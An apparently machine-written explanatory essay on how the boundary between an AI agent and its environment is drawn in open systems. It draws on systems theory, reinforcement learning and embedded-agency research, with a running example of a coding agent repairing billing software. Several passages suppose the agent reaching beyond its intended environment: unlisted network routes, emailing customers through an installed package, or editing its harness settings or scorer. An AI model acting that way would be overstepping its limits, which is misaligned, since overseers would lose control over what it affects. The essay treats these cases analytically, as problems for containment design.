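# Deciding what belongs to an AI agent's environment when the system is open

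## What are an agent's environment and an open system?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in response, and its environment is what the information comes from and what the actions affect. A chess program is an agent whose environment is a board and an opponent. Researchers use the same terms for warehouse robots, trading programs and systems built on language models that write and repair software. Every such description counts some things as the agent and others as its environment, and leaves the rest out. This division is easy for chess but harder for a program that can open files, install other people's code and send messages, because it may gain access to things that nobody listed beforehand. Such a program is part of an open system, a term from biology that is much older than the software.

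### Systems, open and closed

Ludwig von Bertalanffy (1968), in *General System Theory*, defined systems as "sets of elements standing in interaction". He admitted that this definition looks too vague to teach anyone much, and critics have argued that it is. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, points out that any set of things is related in some way, if only logically, so such definitions make nearly everything bigger than an electron a system. He proposes treating a system as a way of looking at part of the world, but does not conclude that all ways of looking are equally good.

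The boundary is where the system ends and the environment begins. The Open University's *Systems thinking and practice*, a free introductory course, limits the environment to outside things that may matter for understanding the system, so most of the universe is neither system nor environment. The course borrows an example from the social theorist Donald Schon, who in 1971 described a "blindness system" made up of people with severe visual impairments, the about 800 agencies that serve them, the research behind the services and the laws that govern them. The welfare and health services that help blind people under other headings lie outside this official system, and families and neighbours lie further out. An analyst who stops at the agencies is studying something real, but can't explain the case of a blind person who manages well because a neighbour does the shopping. Computers raise the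 same difficulty, and the course leaves open whether a "computer system" includes the software, its operators, the data and what people use it for.

Von Bertalanffy called a system open if it imports and exports material, as a living cell does, and closed if no material enters or leaves it, as with chemicals in a sealed vessel. He traced the idea to his own 1940 paper and to work Burton published in 1939. Ryan notes that later writers extended the definition to include flows of energy and information. In software, the flows that matter are mostly of information and participants (users, other programs and other agents).

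A small calculation of von Bertalanffy's shows why the distinction matters to anyone who wants to predict something. Let Q be the concentration of a substance in a vessel. The substance flows in at a constant rate E, and a reaction uses it up at a rate proportional to the amount present, with constant k. Then

dQ/dt = E − kQ,

and Q approaches E/k as time passes. With an inflow of 10 units an hour and k = 0.5, the concentration settles at 20, whether the vessel was empty at the start or held 50. Double the inflow and it settles at 40. In a closed vessel, by contrast, the final state depends on what was inside at the beginning. Von Bertalanffy gave the name equifinality to this indifference to the starting point. He could prove it only for certain cases, and it holds only where the open system does reach a steady state. Even so, the simple case carries a warning. Someone who has made a perfect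 inventory of the vessel and overlooked the pipe will get the long-run answer wrong.

### The loop between agent and environment

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from rewards, supplies the usual formal picture of an agent. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, set the picture out in a chapter called *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Time advances in steps. At step t the agent receives the state Sₜ, a description of the situation, and selects an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and the next state Sₜ₊₁. A run of the process is therefore a chain:

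S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, …

A single function, p(s′, r | s, a), describes everything the environment does. It gives the probability that the state s′ and the reward r come next when the agent takes action a in state s. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it selects action a in state s.

Their example of a can-collecting robot illustrates the notation. The state is the battery's charge, either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, return to recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can, and −3 if the battery dies during a search and somebody has to rescue it.

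To compare policies one needs a measure of how well each does in the long run. The return is the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state under a policy, vπ(s), is the return to expect on average when starting from that state and following that policy. Suppose, to put in some numbers, that a successful search yields two cans on average, that a search begun on a high battery leaves it high 80 per cent of the time, that a search begun on a low battery ends in rescue 40 per cent of the time, and that γ is 0.9. A robot that searches when the charge is high and recharges when it is low then has a value of about 16.9 from a full battery. One that always searches has a value of about 14.4. The first policy is better, and "better" here means nothing more than a higher expected total.

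All of this relies on the state being informative enough. A state has the Markov property if it includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Sutton and Barto stress that this is a requirement on the state, and so on the person who chooses what it includes. If old batteries drained faster than new ones, the charge level alone would no longer be enough, and the modeller would have to add the battery's age. Often the agent does not receive the full state. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) explains that in the partially observable version of the model, the agent receives only an observation, which may leave out much of what determines the next step. The paper also criticizes the field for having a standard mathematical model of an environment but no standard model of an agent. A theory that describes only the environment in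 detail offers little guidance about where the agent stops.

### Where the agent stops

Sutton and Barto's rule is that anything an agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. Even a robot's motors, joints and sensors count as environment, because the agent can choose which command to send to a motor but cannot directly decide where the arm will be. By the same reasoning, a person's muscles and skeleton are part of the environment too. In the can-collecting robot, the agent is only the part that decides whether to search, wait or recharge, while the battery, the gripper and even the navigation software belong to its environment.

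This rule depends on what an agent controls, regardless of what it knows. An agent may have a complete description of its environment and still face a hard problem, just as someone may understand exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it.

Sutton and Barto always place the computation of reward in the environment, even when the machinery that does it is inside the robot's casing. They argue that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. Unlike the imperfection of the motors, which is simply a fact about them, this is a condition the designer has to create, and labeling the reward "environment" on a diagram does not create it.

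Other authors draw the boundary between agent and environment differently. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* divides an agent into a controller and a body, and the body includes the sensors and actuators that Sutton and Barto place outside the agent. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* places the function that scores performance outside both the agent and the environment, and calls the environment and that function together the "task environment". None of these conventions is wrong, but two people who use different ones can call the same robot an agent and disagree about whether its camera is part of that agent.

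Sutton and Barto let the boundary between agent and environment depend on the purpose. In their example of a bioreactor, a heated vat of bacteria, the agent's actions are target temperatures, and lower-level controllers work the heating elements. For a robot arm that has to move quickly and smoothly, the actions are the voltages at each joint. A single complicated robot can contain several agents, each part of the others' environment. In an exercise, they ask readers whether a driver's actions should begin at the muscles, at the pedals, where the tyres meet the road, or at the choice of destination. Moving the boundary can also change the best achievable values of states and actions. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that a step that shrinks the image on a game screen can count as part of the agent or the environment, and that these values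 generally differ between the two choices.

### A coding agent and its candidates

Suppose a company's billing program charges some customers twice, and the company asks a coding agent to find and fix the fault. The agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The model cannot open a file by itself. It writes a request to open one, other software carries out the request, and the contents come back as text. This is the same loop as the robot's, except that text goes in both directions. When the model is being trained, it also receives a reward. A test gives a verdict at the end instead.

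What should count as the environment? There are at least nine candidates.

| Candidate | Its part in the repair |
|---|---|
| Harness | The software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and carries out its actions |
| Memory | Notes from earlier steps or earlier jobs, which the harness stores and feeds back to the model |
| Files | The billing program's code, its settings and perhaps its customer records |
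| Test suite | Small programs that check whether the billing program behaves correctly |
| Scorer | The program or person that decides whether the repair has succeeded |
| Colleagues | Employees who answer questions, review the change or edit the same files |
| Other agents | Programs working on neighbouring tasks, or on the same one |
| Package registry | A public store from which programmers download ready-made code |
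| Internet | Everything else that a network connection can reach |

Sutton and Barto's rule settles a few of these. The harness can refuse to run a command that the model issues, so the harness is part of the environment. A firm that sells the model and harness together will probably call the whole product the agent, which is sensible for comparing products. Memory is harder to place. If the model can freely rewrite its notes, the rule puts them inside the agent, at least until a colleague or another agent can edit them too. The scorer belongs outside because Sutton and Barto stipulate that reward is computed outside the agent. Whether the agent can still alter it depends on details such as where the scorer's files are and who has permission to change them.

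### Three decisions under one word

People who argue about "the boundary" of a system like this often mean different things by it. The agent-environment line separates the agent from its surroundings. Drawing it means deciding, for example, whether the harness is part of the coding agent or something the agent uses. The outer limit separates the surroundings that a model includes from the rest of the world. Setting it means deciding, for example, whether the description stops at the company's files or also includes the package registry. A modeller must also decide which relations to represent among the things inside the limit.

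This last decision is easy to overlook because a list of components looks complete without it. Two engineers might agree that the model alone is the agent and that their description of the system should include the package registry. One represents only downloads, through which the registry can affect the repair. The other also represents uploads, through which the agent can affect the registry and, in turn, strangers who install the code later. Only the second engineer's description can represent harm to those strangers, even though both list the same components.

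The standard terms do little to distinguish the line between agent and environment from the outer limit of what is modelled. In systems theory, the environment is what lies outside the system's boundary. In reinforcement learning, the environment is part of the model and lies outside the agent. The textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* calls an agent together with its environment a "world". The outer limit is the edge of that world, which has surroundings of its own. Sutton and Barto define the environment as everything outside the agent, which fixes the agent-environment line but leaves the outer limit to whoever specifies the states. In practice, the outer limit depends on what the modeller leaves out, usually without discussion. For example, nobody modelling the can-collecting robot includes the price of aluminium.

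### The intended and the actual environment

An environment's outer limit is a choice about how to describe it, and leaving something out of the description does not disconnect it from the agent. Suppose the company's engineers test their coding agent on a copy of the billing program, using a machine they believe is connected only to the package registry. Their belief describes the intended environment, which is what the designers think the agent can affect and be affected by. The actual environment is everything the agent can affect and be affected by during the run. If the route to the registry also allows other traffic, the actual environment includes much of the internet, even if the agent never sends a message there.

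Leaving something out of the model is not in itself a mistake of this kind. The engineers know that the machine needs electricity, and they leave out the power station because it makes no difference to what they want to learn. But they falsely believe that the agent has no network route, and this error affects any conclusion that relies on the agent's isolation. If the agent repairs the fault, they may credit it with working out a solution that it found online. If it damages a file on another machine, they may not look for the damage, because they have no reason to think the agent could cause it.

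The actual environment can also be smaller than the intended one. Suppose the designers believe the agent can read the billing program's documentation, but a wrong permission setting blocks access to the folder containing it. The agent fails, and the engineers attribute the failure to a lack of skill, although a colleague without access to the folder would have failed too.

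## Why can the boundary of an open system not always be fixed in advance?

The engineers who believed their test machine could reach only the package registry could have found their mistake by checking the network settings. Checks like this settle many questions about boundaries, but not all, because some of the facts that decide where a boundary should go are missing when the modeller has to draw it. A participant may not have arrived yet, or nobody may have thought of a possibility that later matters. Several obstacles of this kind exist, some more serious than others. Some make the agent-environment line uncertain, and others make the outer limit uncertain.

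### The purpose of the description

The most general obstacle comes from the philosophy of complex systems, whose many parts affect one another in ways that are hard to trace. In *Why We Cannot Know Complex Things Completely*, Cilliers argues that such systems are open and that interactions cross any boundary drawn around them. The meaning of any part depends on its relations to other things, and those relations have no obvious end. People still understand things in real time with finite means, so they must leave out most of these relations, and the context in which they are trying to understand something determines which ones. Cilliers earlier called this framing in *Complexity and Postmodernism* (1998), where the purpose of a description usually determines how far the system extends.

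Cilliers also doubts that a complex system has much of an interior. If the boundary consists of the elements that deal directly with the outside, almost everything in a richly connected system is near it, because every element is only a few connections from the outside. He describes such a boundary as "folded in". One function in the billing program, for example, might call a tax library that strangers maintain, read exchange rates from a bank and write to a log that an accountant opens. The program's boundaries also connect what they separate, as an eardrum separates the outer ear from the inner ear but lets sound through. The harness keeps the model apart from the company's files and is also the model's only means of reading them.

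Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the coding agent can repair the double charges, and a security officer wants to know whether it could leak customer records. The engineer can ignore the log, but it is central to the security officer's question because the agent might copy a customer's address into it. They need different boundaries, and both of their descriptions are accurate. OpenKM's *Boundaries of systems*, a page from a wiki on knowledge management, quotes the systems theorist Donella Meadows: "There is no single, legitimate boundary to draw around a system."

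Cilliers holds that reality constrains descriptions, so he does not treat all boundaries as equally good. He also warns that boundaries can become so vague that they leave nothing to say. His argument rules out a boundary that serves every purpose, but it doesn't show that boundaries can't be fixed beforehand. The engineer has only one purpose, and she can draw a suitable boundary before the test begins. The argument matters more to people who don't yet know what they will want to ask, or who reuse an old boundary for a new question. *Complexity Science*, a paper that draws on Cilliers, warns that a boundary that worked before may not be appropriate again, even when the two situations look the same. Deciding whose purpose should count is partly a question of values.

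### Participants who come and go

The list of participants may remain unsettled even when the purpose is settled. Carl Hewitt raised this problem for software in "The Challenge of Open Systems", a 1985 article in *BYTE*. *Open Systems*, by Hewitt and de Jong, describes computer systems in which different groups develop the parts independently because they compete, work in different places or have different responsibilities. The parts keep changing, and all they have in common is the ability to communicate. *Markets and Computation*, a 1988 paper by Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, uses "open systems" for evolving software spread over many computers that "serves different owners pursuing different goals". Nobody in such a system can keep a complete list of its members.

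The package registry is a system of this kind. On Monday, the company can list every package its billing program uses. On Tuesday, a maintainer may release a new version of one of them, and on Wednesday she may transfer the package to someone the company has never heard of.

*Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Soh and Doshi, 2023) divides openness into three types according to what changes. Its examples include firefighting robots that leave to recharge and businesses whose goals shift with the market, but the division also fits the billing repair.

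| Type of openness | What changes | In the billing repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agent openness | Which agents are present | A second coding agent starts editing the same files |
| Task openness | Which tasks exist | A customer reports a new fault, or a manager cancels the repair |
| Type openness | What the agents present can do, or what they want | An update allows the second agent to release code to customers |

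Some later papers, including *PLATO* (2026), call the last type "frame openness". *PLATO* traces the earliest definition of openness to 2001, when it meant adding agents beyond the initial set. All these types of openness differ from chance. A die roll is unpredictable, but we can list the six possible results beforehand, so the function p(s′, r | s, a) from reinforcement learning can describe it. In an open system, the list of possibilities itself changes. *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (2026), a report on a contest for agents in open systems, makes this distinction when it describes openness as going beyond random changes of state.

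Mathematical models of openness handle only part of this. *TANDEM* (2026) starts from a population 𝒩 of agents. At each step t, some of them form the operating group, Iᵗ, and a rule moves agents in and out of it. The state also includes Kᵗ, the set of tasks present at that step, and the actions open to an agent depend on those tasks. If the population is {a, b, c}, the group might be {a, b} now and {b, c} a moment later, but it can never include d. The modeller sets the outer boundary by listing every agent that might take part, and the state records which of them are present. This works well wherever such a list exists. The company's payroll lists its employees, but the company has no list of the people who might publish a package next month.

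Experiments have the same restriction. In *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025) studied how openness affects credit assignment, the problem of working out which agent or action caused a result. They trained two standard learning methods on a simulated wildfire with three firefighters and two fires on a grid of nine squares. In the open versions, firefighters dropped out to recharge or make repairs, new fires started, and wear on the equipment changed its range and power. After 160,000 training episodes, both methods earned their highest average reward with no openness and their lowest with all three types of openness together. Changes in equipment alone lowered the reward least. Training also took about 1.2 times as long under openness.

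Saleh Abadi and Soh conclude that the methods credited the wrong agents and actions. That may be so, but rewards would probably have fallen even with perfect credit assignment, because new fires and absent firefighters also make the job harder. The learning methods also needed fixed-size inputs, so Saleh Abadi and Soh reserved empty slots for agents and tasks that might be missing. They call this a workaround and expect worse results without it. Their experiment therefore provides evidence about known firefighters who leave and come back, but little about firefighters who weren't known in advance.

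### A reach that grows

An agent can also change its own boundaries by acquiring tools. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) repeats an example from the physicist Niels Bohr of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the person may use the stick to act and observe, or it may be just another object in the room.

Suppose the coding agent looks for the fault by writing a short script that finds every place where the billing program charges a card. The agent can rewrite the script at will, so by Sutton and Barto's rule this new script belongs to the agent. If the agent then saves the script in a shared folder that only colleagues can edit, the script becomes part of the environment. An agent-environment line that was correct when the modeller drew it could therefore become wrong within hours.

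The outer limit can move in the same way. The agent might install a package for reading invoices and find that the package can also send email. The agent being tested could then email customers who were far outside the engineers' description.

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that do office and technical work, treats this sort of discovery as a matter of degree. It defines the agent as the model together with its harness, and the "task world" as the objects, interfaces, rules and other actors that matter to the task. At one extreme, someone specifies this world along with the request, as when a system answers questions about a passage it has received. At the other, the agent has to discover it while working, including which files are relevant, what other people have done to them and what it has permission to do. In one test, a bank customer asks an agent to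 unlock a card. The agent has to look up the bank's policy and the card's status to find out that a security hold forbids this and that it must offer to refer the customer to the security team.

The people who built that test already knew about the security hold. An agent may have to discover things during a run that its designers already know, so this kind of openness does not by itself prevent them from fixing the boundary in advance. The difficulty arises when the designers don't know either, which is fairly common outside tests because few companies have an accurate inventory of their own files and permissions.

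Strictly speaking, the agent's reach never grew. The package was in the registry from the start, so the agent could always have sent email, and its actual environment always included the customers. But to work out the full extent of that environment beforehand, the engineers would have to consider every program the agent could download or write, and everything each program could do. They can avoid this impossible job by restricting the machine instead. A list of the agent's tools becomes incomplete when the agent makes a new one, but a restriction on the machine may still hold. For example, if the machine has no connection to any network, no program on it can send email.

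### Channels that nobody listed

The people who build a barrier block the channels they thought of, but they may miss others. The usual picture of an agent makes this task look easy because the only channels are actions going out and observations and rewards coming in. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, calls an arrangement "Cartesian" if nothing else can cross between agent and environment, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. His two examples of events that this picture excludes are a person eating a psychedelic mushroom, which changes how she thinks as well as what she sees, and an agent dropping an anvil on its own head.

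The notation of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment affects the agent only through the states and rewards it sends, because the environment's function p and the agent's policy π are separate. The environment can send any sequence of these, and the agent may learn from them by its own rules, but p has no output that overwrites π. The notation therefore can't represent a mushroom that changes the agent's policy directly.

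*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when we drop this assumption and treat the agent as a physical part of the world, made of components that other things can modify. *Embedded Agents* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018), an online version of the work, contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who is inside the world she is trying to affect. Agents like Emmy have no well-defined input and output channels, and they are smaller than their environment.

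Much of this work uses AIXI as a point of contrast. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns by considering every environment a computer program could describe. No real computer could run it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the original AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment is no longer among the environments AIXI considers, so theorems that assume it is no longer apply.

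The coding agent could easily end its own run, because the harness runs on the same machine as the billing program. If the agent starts a test that uses up all the memory, the operating system may shut the harness down, although nobody listed "using up the memory" among the agent's actions. The agent could also edit the settings file from which the harness reads its instructions. If the agent is the model and harness together, as in Xu and colleagues' definition, it has then altered itself by way of its environment. If the agent is the model alone, it has only altered its surroundings, and it will receive different text at the next step. Defining the agent as the model alone removes this particular violation of the boundary but not all of them, since the model is itself a file on some computer.

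A defender of the Cartesian picture can repair it case by case. Once the engineers know about the memory problem, they can add a state in which the harness has stopped and the run is over. They can also put the agent's alterable settings into the state, so that p can change them. These repairs use the existing mathematics, but each comes after somebody has noticed the channel. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* tries a more general remedy, in which AIXI predicts its own actions along with its observations instead of treating its actions as coming from outside. It reports both positive and negative results.

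In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) would give up more assumptions. They object that assuming a boundary around the agent also determines which kinds of interaction can take place, and leaves out the processes by which agents become distinct from their surroundings in the first place. They propose starting without an agent, an environment or a distinction between the two. They admit that an idea becomes harder to make concrete with fewer assumptions, and their proposal is too abstract for anyone who has to test a coding agent now.

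### Possibilities that nobody listed

Even when the participants are fixed and every channel is known, the modeller still has to decide which possibilities to consider. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) with a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage put the decision in a table with two states of the world (the egg is good or it is rotten), three acts, and a consequence for each combination. The table leaves out the weather, the price of eggs and nearly everything else. Savage called a simplified situation like this a small world, in contrast to the grand world that includes every detail.

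A small world does no harm if the missing details would not change the decision. The coding agent can supply an example in which they would. Say that its repair can use either the newest version of a package or an older one that the company has already inspected. If both work, the newest is worth 10 to the company and the older one 8, so a table with the single state "both work" favours the newest. Now split that state in two. There is a 95 per cent chance that the newest version stays harmless and a 5 per cent chance that it contains hidden code that will later cost the company 100. The newest version is then worth

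0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

on average, and the older one, still worth 8, is the better choice. The arithmetic is easy once somebody has thought of hidden code, but no amount of arithmetic on the first table would have brought it up. Savage thought it unlikely that a badly chosen small world would take people in, but he admitted that he could not give a usable criterion for recognizing one.

AI researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to write down what a machine needs to know before it acts. John McCarthy called it the qualification problem. A rowing boat will take you across a river, provided that it has oars, the oars aren't broken, they fit the rowlocks, the boat doesn't leak, and so on indefinitely. The rule that a repair has worked if the test suite passes needs similar qualifications, because somebody may have disabled the relevant test, another job may have altered the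 test data, or the machine's clock may be wrong.

McCarthy's remedy was to let the machine assume that the only obstacles are those it has reason to believe in, and withdraw its conclusion if it learns of another. The machine can then act without a complete list of qualifications, but it must treat every conclusion as provisional. McCarthy (1988), in *Formalizing Open Reasoning*, later set out to capture in mathematical logic what he called "open reasoning", in contrast to "closed reasoning".

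A complete list may also be impossible for a structural reason. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models an agent as a small machine simulated by its environment, so the environment always has more capacity than any agent inside it. The agent's engineers live in the same world and face the same limit. They can still describe a small part of the world completely, and they can set a boundary without listing what is inside it. For example, "everything on this disk" covers files that nobody has ever opened, though it doesn't identify which of them will matter.

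### Systems with joints

The best counterargument is that some systems do have natural dividing lines. Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, argued in "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962) that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. Each group behaves almost independently over a short time, and the other groups affect it only in aggregate over a long time.

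His example was the flow of heat in a building. Suppose two equal rooms are perfectly insulated from the outside, one at 24 degrees and the other at 8, and the wall between them is thick enough that the temperature difference takes ten hours to halve. A model of the warm room alone that predicts a constant 24 degrees is off by only about half a degree after one hour, but by 6 degrees after twenty hours, when the room has cooled to 18. Whether the wall is a good boundary for the model therefore depends on how far ahead it has to predict.

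Simon also had a reason to expect such joints to be common. In his example, a watchmaker has a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part, and any unfinished assembly falls apart when he is interrupted. If his watch has a thousand parts and no stable subassemblies, he will complete about 44 of every million he starts. A rival who builds in stable units of ten parts will complete about 90 per cent of the units she starts, and will lose little when she is interrupted. Simon inferred that complex things are much more likely to arise if they are built from stable units.

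Cilliers (2001), in *Boundaries, hierarchies and networks in complex systems*, accepts that systems need hierarchies but argues that real hierarchies don't nest neatly, because some relationships cut across them. A coding agent can create such a relationship when a company keeps its billing code, staff messages and links to the registry separate but gives the agent access to all three.

Operational closure is another way to find a natural boundary. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela observed that a living cell makes its own components, including its membrane. The processes that produce one another in this way form a closed set, and its edge does not depend on anybody's purpose. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann extended the idea to society, and held that a legal system, for example, can operate only in legal terms. Cilliers objects that this makes it hard to see how anyone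 could intervene in such a system from outside. A cell still dies if somebody heats the dish, so closure may settle where a system ends without settling which outside influences a model should include. It also doesn't help much with the coding agent, which produces billing code rather than its own components. OpenKM includes factories among systems that produce something other than themselves, and suggests looking for the boundaries of such systems at their interfaces, but memory use and the settings file bypass the coding agent's official interface.

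Chess is a closed system with a fixed boundary because its rules decide what counts as part of the game. They specify two players, 64 squares and a set of legal moves, so knocking over the board is not a move. A chess tournament is still an open system because these rules don't isolate the players from outside help, which is why organizers look for hidden phones.

Richardson and Lissack, in *On the status of boundaries, both natural and organizational*, draw a related contrast between complicated systems, such as computers, whose subsystems are prescribed and fixed, and complex ones, whose internal boundaries form and dissolve. These boundaries vary widely in how long they last. A proton will outlast any project that concerns it, an eddy in a turbulent stream disappears almost at once, and organizations fall somewhere in between. Richardson and Lissack acknowledge that they have no evidence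 about how many boundaries there are of each sort. Still, together with Simon's rooms, their idea suggests a sensible standard, that a boundary must last as long as the question it was drawn to answer.

Engineers can sometimes fix the boundary of an open system well enough in advance, but they probably can't always do so. Suppose a company puts its coding agent on a disconnected machine with frozen copies of every package, asks only whether the agent's repair passes the tests within an hour, and wipes the machine afterwards. The engineers may have overlooked some channel, but the risk is small for such a narrow question. If the company instead sets the same agent to work for a month, with a live package registry, colleagues who come and go, and a manager who keeps thinking of new jobs for it, the engineers can still draw a boundary on the first day, but they should expect to redraw it before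 the month is over.

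## What changes when the line between agent and environment is moved?

Engineers can move the line between agent and environment without changing any hardware or code. The agent then behaves as before and earns the same rewards, but the best performance that could be expected of it may change. Jiang analyzed this for reinforcement learning in 2019, starting with a routine that shrinks images.

### One program with two optimal values

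Suppose a program learns to play a video game from the picture on the screen. A neural network chooses the moves, but a small routine first shrinks, or downsamples, the picture so that the network has less to process. Downsampling removes detail, so two different screens can produce the same small picture.

The routine sits between the game and the network, and a modeller can put it on either side of the line without changing what the computer does. If the routine belongs to the agent, the environment sends out full screens, and each one is a state. If it belongs to the environment, the states are the small pictures.

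Moving the line can change the optimal value function, Q\*(s, a), which many learning programs try to estimate. It gives the average return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. This average covers everything that might happen given s, so it depends on how much s includes. If the states are full screens, Q\* can assign different values to two screens that become identical when shrunk, but if the states are the shrunken pictures, it has to assign them the same value.

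Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely states, A and B, and only one action, which earns 0 in A and 1 in B. The correct value of the action depends on where the line between agent and environment is drawn. If the agent sees the state, Q\*(A) = 0 and Q\*(B) = 1. If it doesn't, the action earns 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the correct value is 0.5 in both states.

The agent has nothing to decide when it has only one action, so the example shows only that the predictions change. If we add a second action, where we draw the line also affects how we judge the agent. Suppose the agent can go left or right. Left earns 1 in A and 0 in B, and right earns 0 in A and 1 in B. An agent that always goes left earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average.

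| | States are A and B | A and B look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible average reward | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average reward from always going left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortfall | 0.5 | 0 |

Always going left is therefore an optimal policy if the shrinking routine counts as part of the environment, because nothing could do better with what the agent received. If the routine counts as part of the agent, the same policy misses half of the available reward, and an engineer can fairly say that the agent threw away information it needed.

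The middle row does not change, because the average reward of a fixed policy depends only on what the program does when it runs. The average over starting states stays the same, but the value of each state can change. In the example with one action, only one policy exists. Its values average 0.5 wherever the line is drawn, but they are 0 and 1 under one line and 0.5 and 0.5 under the other.

A modeller can push the line much further by including in the state every random event that will ever affect the agent, such as the order of the whole deck in a card game. Once the deck is shuffled, nothing about such an environment is random. Jiang calls this extreme choice "boundary 0". Any problem can be modelled this way, but doing so doesn't help the learning methods that work much better when nothing is random. The optimal values are now those of a player who knows every card to come, and an ordinary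 player, who can't see the deck, could not make predictions that match them.

A badly placed line can also spoil training. Jiang describes what amounts to a game that ends in room A or room B, each with its own winning button. Earlier moves can raise the chance of reaching room A from 50 per cent to as much as 100 per cent. The learner cannot tell the rooms apart, so it should steer towards A and then press A's button. An expert who can tell them apart wins in either room and has no reason to steer, so a learner trained to copy this expert may learn nothing about steering.

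### A guarantee that does not need the line

Data usually can't show which line is correct. Suppose a program sees thousands of screens, each only once, and receives a reward of 0 or 1 for each. The rewards might be coin tosses unrelated to the screens, in which case 0.5 is the right prediction for all of them. Or an intricate rule might determine each reward from its screen, in which case 0.5 is always wrong. Both produce what looks like a random string of zeros and ones. To tell them apart, the engineers would have to return to the same screen and try again, which may be possible in a simulator but seldom is in the outside world.

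Jiang's solution is to state the theory's assumptions in a way that makes no reference to the line. He applies it to fitted Q-iteration, a standard method that learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. The method starts with an arbitrary function f that predicts values. In each round it fits a new function to the targets

r + γ max f(s′, a′),

where r is the reward on record, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The usual analysis requires that the program can represent the exact average of these targets in every state. Jiang requires only that the predictions be right on average over every mix of states and actions that some policy could bring about.

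In the example with one action, the only possible mix is half A and half B, and the average reward is 0.5. The predictions (0, 1) pass this test, and so do (0.5, 0.5). Unfortunately, so do (1, 0), which get both states backwards. Jiang therefore adds a condition on the squared error, the quantity the method tries to make small. If g is a valid set of predictions and f′ is any other set the program could produce, then

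error(f′) − error(g) = the average squared distance between f′ and g.

A program that can't distinguish A from B must predict the same number for both. If the outcome is 0 for A and 1 for B, and the two are equally common, predicting 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25. Predicting 0.7 gives 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.29, which is worse by 0.04, the square of the distance between 0.7 and 0.5. So 0.5 is valid for this program. If a program can also predict 0 for A and 1 for B, it can avoid all error, and 0.5 is no longer valid. The backward predictions, 1 for A and 0 for B, have an error of 1 and fail as soon as the program can produce something better. Correctness now depends on which predictions the program can make, and nobody has to say who owns the shrinking routine.

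From these assumptions Jiang proves that the policy learned after k rounds has an average return no more than

2/(1 − γ) × ( √(Cε)/(1 − γ) + γᵏVₘₐₓ )

below that of the policy which follows the valid predictions. Here ε limits the fitting error in each round, C measures how much worse the errors can be on situations that the recorded experience covers poorly, and Vₘₐₓ is the largest possible value. If the fit is perfect, γ is 0.9 and Vₘₐₓ is 10, the gap is at most 200 × 0.9ᵏ, or about 1 after 50 rounds and 0.005 after 100.

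This guarantee compares the program with the best that its own predictions support, so an engineer can't use it to work out how much a sharper picture would help. For that, she has to compare the two sides of the line, as in the table. Jiang doesn't want to abolish the ordinary analyses, because their stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier. His own conditions are still laborious to check, since they cover every function the program could produce and every mix of situations.

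### Notebooks and tidy desks

A shrinking routine takes information away from an agent, but a tool may add some. In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta suggests that the usual distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding. Bohr's stick is a simple example, since it can be a tool or just another object. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an object like this can become part of a mind.

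Andy Clark and David Chalmers began the modern argument with "The Extended Mind" in 1998. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) retell its main example in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*. Inga and Otto are going to the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything in a notebook he always carries, so he looks the address up there. Clark and Chalmers claim that if the notebook is always available to Otto, it does the same job as Inga's memory, and that only habit makes us count her memory as part of the mind but not his notebook.

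Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply that this confuses coupling with constitution. A gardener may depend on a hose all summer, but the hose is still not part of the gardener. Otto's dependence on his notebook likewise shows that the two are coupled, but not that the notebook is part of his mind. Adams also objects that the notebook lacks any "mark of the cognitive", because its symbols are inert until somebody reads them.

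Some defenders have since changed the claim, saying that a notebook need not work like memory as long as the two work well together. This avoids the problem that reading a page is not much like remembering. Others hold that sense-making happens in the continuing activity of person and notebook together, so it was never located inside the skull. Adams and Aizawa could still ask why either view makes the notebook part of Otto, since the same could also be true of a good conversation.

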